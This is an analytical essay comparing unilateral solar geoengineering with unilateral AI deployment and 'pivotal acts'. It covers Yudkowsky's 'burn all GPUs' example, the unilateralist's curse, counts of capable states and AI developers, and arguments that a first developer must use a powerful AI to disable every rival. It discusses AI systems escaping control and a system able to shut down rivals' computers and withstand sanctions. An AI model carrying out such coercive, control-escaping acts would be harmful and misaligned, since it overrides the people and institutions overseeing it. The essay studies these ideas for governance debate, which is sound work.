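# Unilateral solar geoengineering as an analogy for unilateral AI deployment and pivotal acts

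## What stratospheric aerosol injection and a pivotal act would each do

Solar geoengineering and very powerful AI both raise the question of whether one actor may change everyone's situation to avert a danger to everyone. Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth, and a single country could in principle do this for the whole planet. Some people who write about the dangers of very powerful AI think that whoever has it first may need to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that ends the period in which somebody could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. Either step is unilateral if the actor takes it without the agreement of the others affected and, if need be, against their opposition.

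Warming has already been measured, whereas the danger from AI is a forecast. According to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, the decade from 2015 to 2024 was about 1.24°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and warming would peak at about 3.1°C this century under current climate policies. The AI forecast assumes that developers will not be able to align very capable systems (make them reliably pursue what their developers or users intend) in time. It also assumes that several frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time, could each build a system that escapes control. The risk period is the time during which they could build such a system and nothing reliably prevents it.

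### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

The leading form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft would spread a thin haze of reflective particles, most likely sulfate, in the stratosphere. Horton's *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis* mentions calcite and diamond dust as alternatives, but scientists have already measured the effects of sulfate that large volcanic eruptions put in the stratosphere. Global temperatures fell by about 0.5°C in the year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991.

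The stratosphere begins roughly 8 kilometres above the poles and 17 kilometres above the equator. Particles released there can stay up for a couple of years because they are above most of the clouds and rain that wash particles out of the lower atmosphere. Skeptical Science's *Revisiting the Geoengineering Question* estimates that getting the same cooling from the lower atmosphere would take about 50 times as much sulfur.

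Energy reaches the Earth as sunlight and leaves it as heat radiation, and greenhouse gases hold back part of the outgoing heat. SAI would cool the Earth by reducing the incoming sunlight, typically by around 1 per cent (Global Tipping Points, *Solar geoengineering*, 2023), without removing any greenhouse gases. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection on the geopolitics of climate intervention, expects global temperatures to start falling within months of deployment.

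A country could not use SAI to cool only its own territory. Horton explains that the particles would quickly circle the hemisphere where aircraft released them and then drift towards its pole, without crossing the equator. Releasing them in only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt away from that hemisphere and disrupt rainfall in the other. To avoid this, a country would have to release particles on both sides of the equator, which would cool the whole world.

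Even a careful deployment would have uneven effects. Reducing sunlight changes the climate differently from reducing greenhouse gases, so no amount of SAI can return both temperature and rainfall to preindustrial levels. SAI would reduce average global rainfall more than the same cooling from emissions cuts would. Climate models sometimes differ on whether rainfall in a particular region would rise or fall.

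How worrying this is depends on the dose. Horton cites a 2019 modelling result by Irvine and colleagues in which solar geoengineering offset half the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide and left no region worse off. The Royal Society is more cautious, noting that only a few models have simulated the effects and that SAI could worsen the climate in some places that nobody can yet identify. These positions are compatible, but the modelling result assumes a moderate, well-spread dose. A government acting alone, in a hurry and with its own weather in mind, might not choose such a dose.

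SAI would leave the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, so the oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide and becoming more acidic. Because the particles fall out of the air while the gases remain, someone would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for many decades or even centuries. Stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. The Royal Society describes SAI as masking warming and regards it as at best a supplement to emissions cuts.

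Nobody has injected aerosols into the stratosphere on a scale that would alter the climate. Kushnir and colleagues wrote in December 2026, in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, that the world has not decided whether to use the technology. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, a plan for the technical research needed for that decision, puts monitored cooling last, after a review of existing evidence, small outdoor experiments (four to eight years) and tests of how particles spread around the globe (four to eleven years). Gruener (2026) observes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that six decades after the first papers, nobody can tell whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly.

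### What counts as a pivotal act

Alignment researchers define a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. To meet that standard, an act has to settle the long-run outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the odds that it goes well. "Pivotal" once covered disasters too, so an AI that wiped out humanity would also have been a pivotal event. Researchers found that they needed a word for the beneficial acts alone, and by late 2021 they had narrowed the term to those and were using "existential catastrophe" for the disasters.

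They call the definition "guarded", meaning that they ask people not to stretch it, and they expect the temptation to be strong. Suppose a funder offers grants to stop AI from destroying humanity, but an applicant would rather write about driverless lorries and unemployment, a paper the applicant knows how to finish. The applicant can always argue that job losses slow growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each step may be true, but driverless lorries are one small influence among thousands on international goodwill. If arguments like this were accepted, almost any project would qualify. A guarded definition separates projects that change which outcome is likely from those that only have some effect on the outcome.

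The standard example of an act that does pass involves uploaded researchers. An AI can build molecular machines, but its designers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs the scans as software. Fifty alignment researchers are scanned, and their uploaded copies work at 10,000 times normal speed, each doing about 27 years of work in a day. The world is not yet safe, because the fifty might still fail, but the device has changed their position completely. They now have centuries to check their work, when otherwise they would have been racing everybody else to solve the problem.

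A deck of cards illustrates the same idea. The aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a catastrophe, and someone deals cards until an ace turns up. The other cards are lesser AI products, and drawing one doesn't change the game. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

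Fewer acts count as pivotal than many users of the term suppose. Destroying every semiconductor factory on Earth is a borderline case at best, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to run on old chips. A delay counts only if someone has a further plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety, or if the delay can last as long as that work takes.

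SAI does not meet this standard. It would keep the planet cooler for decades, but whether that does lasting good depends on what people do about emissions in the meantime. In this respect it is more like destroying the factories than uploading the researchers. The geoengineering literature does not draw this inference, but it affects how far the analogy holds, because the best-studied case of one actor intervening for the whole planet is an intervention that delays a problem without solving it.

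Some alignment researchers would rather drop the term "pivotal act" because it divides a continuous range of actions into two categories and steers people towards heroic deeds. They point out that engineers make complex systems such as nuclear power plants safe through many layers of protection. Defenders of the term answer that powerful AI has no real precedent, and that many helpful measures together may still not end the risk period. Either way, an action that falls short of the threshold is by definition not a pivotal act, whereas a government using SAI could choose to lower global temperatures by a tenth of a degree, or half a degree, and adjust later.

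### Why "burn all GPUs" is not a plan

The best-known example of a pivotal act, and the one readers most often misunderstand, is "burn all GPUs", from Yudkowsky's (2022) *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In this example, an AI would release tiny machines to find and destroy every GPU, the processor on which developers train AI models. Yudkowsky writes in the same passage that nobody should want to do this with a powerful AI, because the machines would have to work all over an extremely complicated open world, which would make the system needlessly hard to align.

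Yudkowsky uses the example of shutting down all the world's GPUs as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would need to be to stop anyone else from destroying the world six months or three years later. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on a system that could do this. Many fail immediately, either because the system they describe is far too weak or because the method no longer keeps a system that strong safe.

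The essay uses an example that Yudkowsky could honestly disown, partly because every pivotal act he knew of was outside what people can respectably propose. But if nobody specifies the act, critics can't scrutinize it the way they can scrutinize SAI, whose proponents have written down the tonnes of sulfur and the latitudes of injection.

### Three ways of acting alone with AI

People often conflate three things that one AI developer might do without the others' consent: release a transformative system, use such a system to stop every rival, or hold back while the others continue.

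Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. A company that released it would change many people's lives without asking them, but its rivals would keep their chips, researchers and plans. The risk period would continue, and perhaps get worse. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too.

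The pivotal act proper is stopping every rival, which restricts other people's ability to act. A country that used SAI would leave its neighbours free to add more sulfate or to look for ways to cancel the cooling. SAI would be a close match only if the country also grounded everyone else's aircraft. A pivotal act of this kind is therefore much more coercive than the geoengineering it is usually compared with, even when the motive is just as public-spirited.

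A developer that holds back alone may achieve little. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that restraint by the leading actors only postpones the danger unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide. It also argues that building a weak, harmless system does not stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous one. Similarly, one government's decision to renounce SAI does not keep aerosols out of the stratosphere if another government goes ahead.

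However, a single refusal can be decisive when a project needs everyone to take part. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, treat this kind of abstention as the mirror image of acting alone, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The same reasoning applies to AI: a developer that refuses to join a worldwide pause can spoil it for everyone, while one that stops building on its own does not stop the others.

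Whether a plan is a pivotal act also depends on how many actors carry it out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) imagines a much more secure internet and a network of devices that send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed all of this, it would be a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed and installed part of it in their own jurisdictions, even though the machinery could be identical. Yudkowsky replied that the scheme sounds mild only because it is vague, and asked who would run the pulse devices and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. These are fair questions, since a process can involve many institutions and still coerce those who stay outside it.

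### What a comparison can establish

Few authors have compared the two technologies. Bostrom and colleagues offer a general model of unilateral action. In one of their opening scenarios, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulfate. Nineteen decide against it, one judges that it would do more good than harm, and the global temperature falls by almost 1°C. The example illustrates the unilateralist's curse: when many well-meaning actors can each take an action, someone who has misjudged it tends to go ahead. The model is abstract enough to cover AI developers, although none of the opening scenarios is about AI.

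AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) explicitly compares geoengineering with AI. The case study treats geoengineering as a valuable technology that large countries have so far declined to use, and discusses whether human-level AI might likewise stay unbuilt. On the AI side, it covers ordinary research into more capable systems and doesn't mention pivotal acts. Bostrom and colleagues use a hypothetical to show how easily one actor might go ahead with geoengineering, while AI Impacts uses the historical record to show that for decades none has.

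The nuclear analogy is the best guide to what such comparisons are good for, because so many people have tried it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that several uses of the analogy hold up despite the usual complaint that the two technologies are too different. Hatz accepts that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI is useful almost everywhere, consists largely of software and comes mostly from private firms.

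Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime in which states would disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. Authors also draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent, and a plan for AI that locked in one country's lead could well be rejected for the same reason. Still, statesmen discussed the Baruch Plan seriously, and some authors cite that fact to show that ideas as drastic as an international monopoly on key resources for AI deserve a hearing. AI doesn't have to behave like uranium for any of these uses, but it would have to if someone copied a nuclear institution and expected it to work unchanged.

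Hatz's evidence shows how scholars use an analogy, but not that policy improved as a result. The review also repeats two cautions about reasoning from history: nobody can rerun events to see what a different choice would have done, and the nuclear age is a single case. SAI has never been deployed, so there are no cases showing what happens after a country goes ahead. Geoengineering can still provide vocabulary for discussing AI, including the "free driver", the actor who wants the most of a cheap intervention and so sets its level for everyone. It also offers well-studied scenarios and a real record of restraint.

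Most of the parallels below are inferences from one field to the other, but AI Impacts lists two of them as similarities, the single actor with global reach and the lack of clear governance.

| Part | One country carrying out SAI | One developer or state carrying out a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Warming, already measured | An AI catastrophe that any of several actors might cause |
| Reach of a single actor | Global | Global |
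| What the act works on | Sunlight reaching the planet | Usually, other actors' ability to build dangerous AI |
| Size | Adjustable | Must pass a threshold |
| What it may leave unsolved | Greenhouse gases, ocean acidification | Alignment, if the act only buys time |
| Upkeep | New particles for decades or longer | Continued prevention, unless the act settles the matter |
| Same result by agreement | Coordinated injection in both hemispheres | A pivotal process |
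| Refusing alone | Others can still inject | Others can still build |
| Governance | Unclear or absent | Unclear or absent |
| Evidence | Climate models, volcanic eruptions | Argument and thought experiments |

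## Who could act alone, and what would move them to

*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) finds that many governments with a few billion dollars to spend could not cool the planet alone, though people often talk as if they could. A country would need to get the particles to the right place year after year without help, and to keep going while other governments tried to make it stop. Money hardly affects whether a country could do either. The paper puts the direct cost of a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year, which every major economy, and perhaps a few companies and individuals, could pay.

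### Ten states with the aircraft, two with the power

The number of countries that could act alone depends on how much cooling they want. Horton and colleagues use a scenario in which stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) makes the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. That means about 0.5°C of cooling a decade, more than twice the rate at which the world is now warming. The group thinks this would be a bad idea, but chose it because it is the most extreme scenario they find politically realistic and because some influential commentators are considering something close to it.

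The scenario calls for releasing between one and ten million tonnes of sulfur a year, high over the tropics and subtropics on both sides of the equator. Sulfur is cheap and easy to buy, but nobody has an aircraft that can carry heavy loads that high, with engines that keep burning in such thin air. The programme would need between just under a hundred and several hundred of these aircraft, and only a small group of established aerospace companies could design and build one. The ten countries on the list are the home countries of those companies: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil.

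Ten is a generous count. The authors define capability as deploying without help from others, yet they name no leading engine maker in Canada, India or Brazil, and no leading airframe maker in the United Kingdom or Japan. Only the other five have both. (The authors do concede that no country makes everything for itself.)

A country would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten now have access to such bases, although Russia's access depends on what happens to its base in Syria and on whether the Wagner Group, a mercenary force, stays in Africa. India may be near enough to the equator to operate from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada lack access but are rich enough that they could probably negotiate it.

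Opposition from other governments shortens the list much more. Horton and colleagues see the United States and China as the only two superpowers, with every other country far behind. In 2023 the United States spent about $916 billion on defence and China about $269 billion, while Russia, the next highest, spent about $109 billion. If India tried to cool the planet against the wishes of both superpowers, China could stop selling it the ingredients that its drug industry depends on. China could also pressure Russia to stop supplying spare parts to the Indian military, and either superpower could attack India's digital networks. Horton and colleagues conclude that India would almost certainly have to give up, but they think nobody can know in advance how a contest between the United States and China would end. No other country could put comparable pressure on either of them.

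They check this reasoning against three episodes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research in Antarctica and an end to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and they got both. They disagreed about Project West Ford, in which the US Air Force put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt but never did, and communications satellites made the idea obsolete before the two countries settled their disagreement.

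Three hand-picked episodes can't prove much, and the paper describes its conclusions as provisional. The nuclear case is also less reassuring than it looks. The superpowers signed their test ban in 1963, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A country that carried out SAI for that long against both superpowers' wishes would have altered everyone's climate.

### Smaller programmes and more desperate governments

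Horton and colleagues limit their conclusion to the 1°C scenario. Any of the ten countries could begin a programme big enough to change the stratosphere worldwide, yet small enough for its government to deny doing significant harm abroad, which is the threshold in international law. The superpowers might tolerate it. If they did, governments would then be arguing about whether to stop an existing programme, and some might have got used to it.

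A small programme would take few resources to start. Physics World's *Could an anti global warming atmospheric spraying program really work* describes a cost study in which a programme begins with eight purpose-built aircraft and about 4,000 flights in its first year, and grows to just under a hundred aircraft by year fifteen. Gernot Wagner, one of the researchers, said that dozens of countries could fund it. SRM360, a website about sunlight reflection, says a country could instead modify existing aircraft and fly them over the poles, where the stratosphere begins lower down, although it would get less cooling for its effort.

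*It Only Takes One*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises an article by Craig Martin and Scott Moore, who think unilateral SAI is becoming more likely as the world warms and is feasible even for moderately developed countries. The opening of Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* illustrates their worry. A heatwave kills twenty million people in India, and the Indian government starts spraying without asking anyone. International law mostly punishes such an act afterwards and rarely prevents it, and a government that has just watched millions of its citizens die may well risk sanctions to avoid another such summer.

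Horton and colleagues are more convincing about ability, because they identify the factories a country would need, and moderately developed countries don't have them. Martin and Moore raise a point about motive that the count of superpowers leaves out. India is one of the ten countries, and the argument that it would have to give up assumes that the United States and China would both want to stop it, which they might not after twenty million deaths.

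Solar geoengineering might not require aircraft. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner (2019) imagine private individuals launching small balloons, each costing $25 to $50 and carrying up to ten kilograms of sulfur dioxide to a height of 20 kilometres. They estimate that launching a hundred million balloons in a year would cool the planet by about 0.1°C the year after. This would take about 270,000 launches a day and cost at least $2.5 billion, for a tenth of the cooling in the 1°C scenario. Lifting enough sulfur to cool the planet appreciably would also take more helium than the world now produces, so the balloons might have to use hydrogen.

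This would be a hopeless way to control the climate, and Reynolds and Wagner admit that the idea is speculative. It makes more sense as a political tactic. Activists might launch balloons as civil disobedience, hoping to shame governments into action. A vulnerable country that didn't dare send up its own aircraft might secretly pay for the balloons. Governments could restrict sales of balloons, helium and sulfur dioxide and watch for launches, but Reynolds and Wagner expect this to work about as well as efforts to control illegal drugs, especially if some states tolerate the launches.

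A hose could deliver coolant more cheaply than carrying it up by balloon. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) proposes a lightweight tube, held up by balloons, that would weigh less than 20 tons and deliver around 100,000 tons of coolant a year, more than 5,000 times its own weight. The paper claims that a great many people could afford one. Horton and colleagues favour aircraft over hoses on cost and technical grounds, but they accept that an unforeseen invention could give the capability to actors they haven't counted.

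### Counting the AI developers

Horton and colleagues don't discuss AI, but their two tests also apply to it. The strongest models on the market come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No developer has announced a system that could stop all its rivals, so we can only count who might become capable of a pivotal act first.

Chinese developers are the closest competitors, and they publish the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at three to six months until recently and nine months now. These are round figures from a newsletter writer, but the gap in computing power, which could keep the lead growing, is better documented. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated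 in November from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

A comparison of two buildings can't settle how two countries compare, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from chip production. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes weaker chips than the American company Nvidia and fewer of them, so it has about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power to sell. The gap in data centres is much smaller, which suggests that China mainly lacks good chips. By the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds and China more than 24, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and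 Schaabi, 2026).

Aircraft makers rely so heavily on the state as a customer and protector that Horton and colleagues can't imagine one building an SAI fleet without its government's approval, at least tacitly. They also rule out a rich individual acting alone, nicknamed "Greenfinger" in the literature, because that person would have to order the aircraft from a company that needs its government's approval.

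AI companies have far more customers. Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users, and a business like that would not go bankrupt if a government cancelled its contracts. But governments can restrict what AI companies need. American export controls are the main reason Huawei trails Nvidia, and Parekh reports that in November the US government and American AI labs moved to cut Chinese developers off from smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. A government that can do this to foreign companies could do at least as much to a domestic one, which is subject to its police and courts.

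But a government would have to know there was something to stop. Nobody can order a hundred giant aircraft in secret, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its models can do, and the leading developers already have stronger models than the ones they sell. A government might therefore find out too late, so AI companies still depend on their governments, but less than aircraft makers do.

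Horton and colleagues' test of power also works differently for AI. A fleet of spraying aircraft doesn't protect its owner against sanctions or missiles, which is why eight of the ten states fail the test. A system that could shut down every rival's computers might well defeat sanctions and missiles too. If so, any developer that passed the technical test would also pass the test of power. A company might then not need a superpower's backing at the decisive moment, though it would still need a superpower to tolerate it in the years before.

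Open-weight models resemble Reynolds and Wagner's balloons in that they make a weaker version of the technology available to many people. A single balloon is harmless, and it would take millions to matter, but if a model could cause a catastrophe, one careless user might be enough. Open weights also give more people the ability to cause a disaster than to prevent one, because a pivotal act requires being ahead of everyone else, and people who download an older model are behind.

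### The free driver and the case for cooperation

Governments have motives for SAI besides heat. According to Lazard, states and companies increasingly treat it as a source of strategic advantage. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, finds people in American policy debates arguing that the United States must not leave the technology to its rivals. Prestige could also be a motive. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, suggests that a conspicuous programme that few other countries could run would display a country's power.

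Even governments that cared only about the climate would want different amounts of cooling. Suppose three countries want the planet cooler by 0.2°C, 0.5°C and 1°C, and each can easily afford it. If the least keen country provides its 0.2°C, the next adds 0.3°C and the keenest adds another 0.5°C, so everyone gets the 1°C that one country wanted. The other two can't reduce the cooling below that by doing less, because once they have stopped spraying they have nothing left to withdraw.

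The country that wants the most solar geoengineering, and can set the dose for everyone by acting alone, is called the free driver. The term plays on "free rider", someone who benefits from other people's emissions cuts without making any. Free riding leads to too few emissions cuts because they are expensive, while free driving leads to too much geoengineering because it is cheap. The economist Martin Weitzman has proposed a voting rule to keep the free driver from setting the dose.

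Caution among AI developers may follow the same pattern. If any of several companies could release a dangerous system, the one most willing to take risks decides how much risk everyone runs, and the others can't lower it by being more careful themselves. The comparison is looser for pivotal acts, because they have no equivalent to the amount of aerosol, which one actor can increase. Frontier AI is also expensive, unlike solar geoengineering, although developers can pay for it out of sales.

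Not everyone accepts that SAI has a free driver. Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, argued that fear of unilateral deployment rests on unexamined assumptions, and that a "logic of multilateralism" pushes states towards cooperation. A country can't get the temperature it wants if others run their own programmes, change their emissions, or use counter-geoengineering to cancel the cooling. Horton considered counter-geoengineering particularly important. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, also thinks people overstate the risk of unilateral deployment, although he sees other serious security risks in SAI. A programme large enough to matter would be hard to hide and easy to attack, so its owner would need the military strength to protect it for as long as it ran.

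*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a unilateral programme is technically conceivable but unlikely to survive politically for the decades it would have to run. Three of its four authors have an interest in that conclusion, because they work for Stardust, a private company developing particles that it presents as well suited to joint programmes. Like many others, the paper quotes Horton in support, and much of the sceptical case, including the count of ten states and two superpowers, comes from him and his co-authors.

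The argument still gives a sensible government strong reasons to expect that a lone programme would fail to deliver the climate it wanted. But a government in the middle of a disaster might start one anyway, or might only need to threaten to. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on what SAI could do to asset prices, points out that a credible threat from a badly damaged country could lead others to organise a joint deployment before that country acted alone. If that happened, Horton would be right that states end up cooperating, and Martin and Moore would be right about why.

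How well the objection transfers to AI depends on whether a pivotal act needs upkeep. SAI needs it for decades, which gives opponents time to interfere. A pivotal act that only gained time would also need upkeep, so it would have the same weakness. An act that settled the matter permanently would be over before opponents had organised, so the logic of multilateralism would not apply.

### The unilateralist's curse

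The unilateralist's curse can arise even among actors who want the same thing, unlike the free-driver problem, which comes from differing preferences. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor estimates the value of an act with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The act therefore happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, and the largest overestimate is likely to grow with the number of actors.

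Suppose that each of n actors independently has a chance p of wrongly judging the act to be good. The chance that all of them get it right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, this becomes 1 − 0.9^n, or 19 per cent for two actors and 65 per cent for ten. Two and ten are the numbers in Horton and colleagues' count. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often governments misjudge such things, but the difference between the two results shows how much depends on whether the superpowers can restrain the other eight.

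The actors' mistakes are correlated, although the formula treats them as independent. Governments rely on the same climate models, and AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If everyone always made the same mistake, the chance of somebody acting would stay at 10 per cent however many actors there were. If they all followed a shared view half the time and judged for themselves the other half, it would be about 38 per cent for ten actors. Shared errors make it less likely that one actor will make a mistake alone, but also less likely that anyone will object when a mistake is made. In AI, p itself may also be higher, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build are less likely to found AI companies.

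Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is trying to do good. A government that wants SAI for strategic advantage, or because it prefers cooler summers than its neighbours do, isn't making an error that better evidence would correct. The more such motives matter, the more the formula understates the danger.

The risk also depends on whether the actors can stop one another. If either superpower could block the other's deployment, a harmful deployment would go ahead only if both misjudged it, and the chance of that happening would fall from 19 per cent to 1 per cent. But vetoes can also block deployments that would do good. If each superpower had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial deployment, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one would block it. If ten such actors held vetoes, the chance would be 65 per cent.

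The model leaves out time pressure when applied to pivotal acts. Its actors lose nothing by waiting, but a developer who expects a rival to shut it down may feel it has to move first, on weaker evidence than it would otherwise accept. That would raise p when the stakes were highest.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. Someone who could act alone for the common good should be less willing to do so than their own estimate suggests, by whatever amount would improve results if everyone in that position did the same. The easiest way to comply is to talk to the others and pool the evidence. Where that's impossible, an actor can reason like a sensible bidder at an auction, who knows that the winning bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the prize the most. An actor who finds that no one else wants to go ahead should likewise take this as a sign of having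 misjudged. Alternatively, the actor can defer to the majority or to an institution that represents the group.

Governments considering SAI could do any of these, since they can discuss sulfur and rainfall openly. An AI developer that pooled its evidence would have to tell rivals about a plan to disable them. It could still follow the auction reasoning in private, but only if it doubted its own judgment, and the actors whom the curse makes dangerous doubt theirs the least.

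### Why nobody has deployed SAI

Nobody has started SAI, though it seems cheap and within reach of several countries. This looks very puzzling given the estimates in the AI Impacts case study of 2023, which puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefits to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting for itself would have a net gain of about $10 billion a year. Coastal cities could do better by building levees, and oil companies would gain too little to risk a backlash in their markets.

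AI Impacts argues that opponents stopped the research, which left large countries knowing too little about the risks to go ahead. Until 2006 climate scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published an essay on it, and by 2009 more than fifty papers were appearing each year. Opposition shifted to outdoor experiments. Researchers attempted two in the stratosphere after 2010, and neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, funders followed their advice, and environmental groups, sometimes together with indigenous groups, campaigned against individual tests.

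Later evidence supports part of this. A primer from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) confirms that opposition from local communities has stopped many experiments. But scientists don't seem to be blocking research any more. When the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* surveyed about 300 climate scientists in 2025, only 6 per cent supported SAI as climate policy, but 54 per cent wanted more research or limited field trials (*Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)*, 2025).

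Geoengineering Monitor, a group that campaigns against the technology, reports in its update *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that research funding almost tripled in 2025. Stardust alone raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, and a company called Make Sunsets already releases balloons and sells "cooling credits" for them.

So the constraint that AI Impacts identified has eased, and still no government has announced a programme. This doesn't refute the case study, since new funding takes years to produce results, but it does suggest that other things are holding governments back, starting with the lack of suitable aircraft. Acting alone also looks less worthwhile if the assumed cost is too low. At the tens of billions a year that Horton and colleagues estimate for their larger scenario, the benefits to a country acting alone might not exceed the cost.

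The direct cost also excludes what other countries might do in response. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* lists sanctions, diplomatic isolation and possibly military strikes, all of which would hit the deploying country immediately, while the benefits would take years to arrive and would be shared by the whole world. Reynolds and Wagner add that the politicians who worry most about warming want to look fully committed to cutting emissions. Few others are asking for SAI either. According to Global Policy Journal's *Solar Geoengineering at a Standstill* (2024), it has limited commercial prospects and little potential for military use. Horton and colleagues found that neither the United States nor China has an official position on it.

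AI Impacts concluded that preventing research can prevent use. That lesson comes late for AI, because nobody maintained a taboo on building more capable models and developers didn't need outdoor experiments that a local campaign could stop. People have held back from SAI partly because few stand to profit from it, which has never been true of AI.

### Holding back alone

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

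A few days later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits.

The curse formula gives a similar result for SAI. If one of ten capable states permanently renounced it, the chance that somebody deploys by mistake would fall only from 65 to 61 per cent. With two capable states, one renunciation would cut that chance from 19 to 10 per cent, so a single state's refusal reduces the risk more when fewer states are capable.

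Only a few developers work at the frontier of AI, yet the modelled delay in dangerous capabilities is just 2 to 3 days. Anthropic is pausing one stage of work on one model, which is far less than renouncing the technology, and its competitors haven't agreed to wait. The estimate doesn't include other benefits of the pause. Six weeks of extra work on security and alignment could make Anthropic's own model safer, whatever the other companies do.

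## The argument that acting alone is the lesser evil

If one company's restraint does so little to postpone the danger, people who take the danger seriously may decide that restraint isn't enough. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that the first developer with a powerful enough AI would have to use it to stop all the others. Scientists had already made a similar argument about the climate, and philosophers have spent years looking for faults in it.

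### Yudkowsky's argument of 2022

In outline, the argument goes:

1. Within a few years of the first AI that could destroy the world, several other developers will be able to build one, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.
2. If all the leading developers hold back, this only happens later, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide.
3. A system too weak to be dangerous can't prevent it. If a weak system could stop the other developers, people could probably stop them already without it.
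4. So while only one or a few actors have a dangerous system, they must use it for a single, very large act that stops everyone else.

The forecast about spread is the easiest to check, though only indirectly, since no current model can destroy the world. The leading developers are close together in late 2026, with Chinese companies only months behind American ones. But Yudkowsky also expected weaker and weaker actors to catch up using a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. So far the leading models still come from companies with enormous data centres, and a shortage of good chips holds Chinese developers back.

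The claim about restraint assumes that nobody can arrange a worldwide halt. The small effect of Anthropic's delay is consistent with the claim but is only weak evidence for it, because Anthropic is one company and the leading developers have never tried to hold back together.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point about weak systems with a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop the next laboratory. His evidence is that people had looked for an act weak enough to be safe but strong enough to work and hadn't found one. He adds that a developer can't stop the others today because they don't want to stop and are about as capable as it is. That is true between companies, but governments are much more powerful than the companies they regulate.

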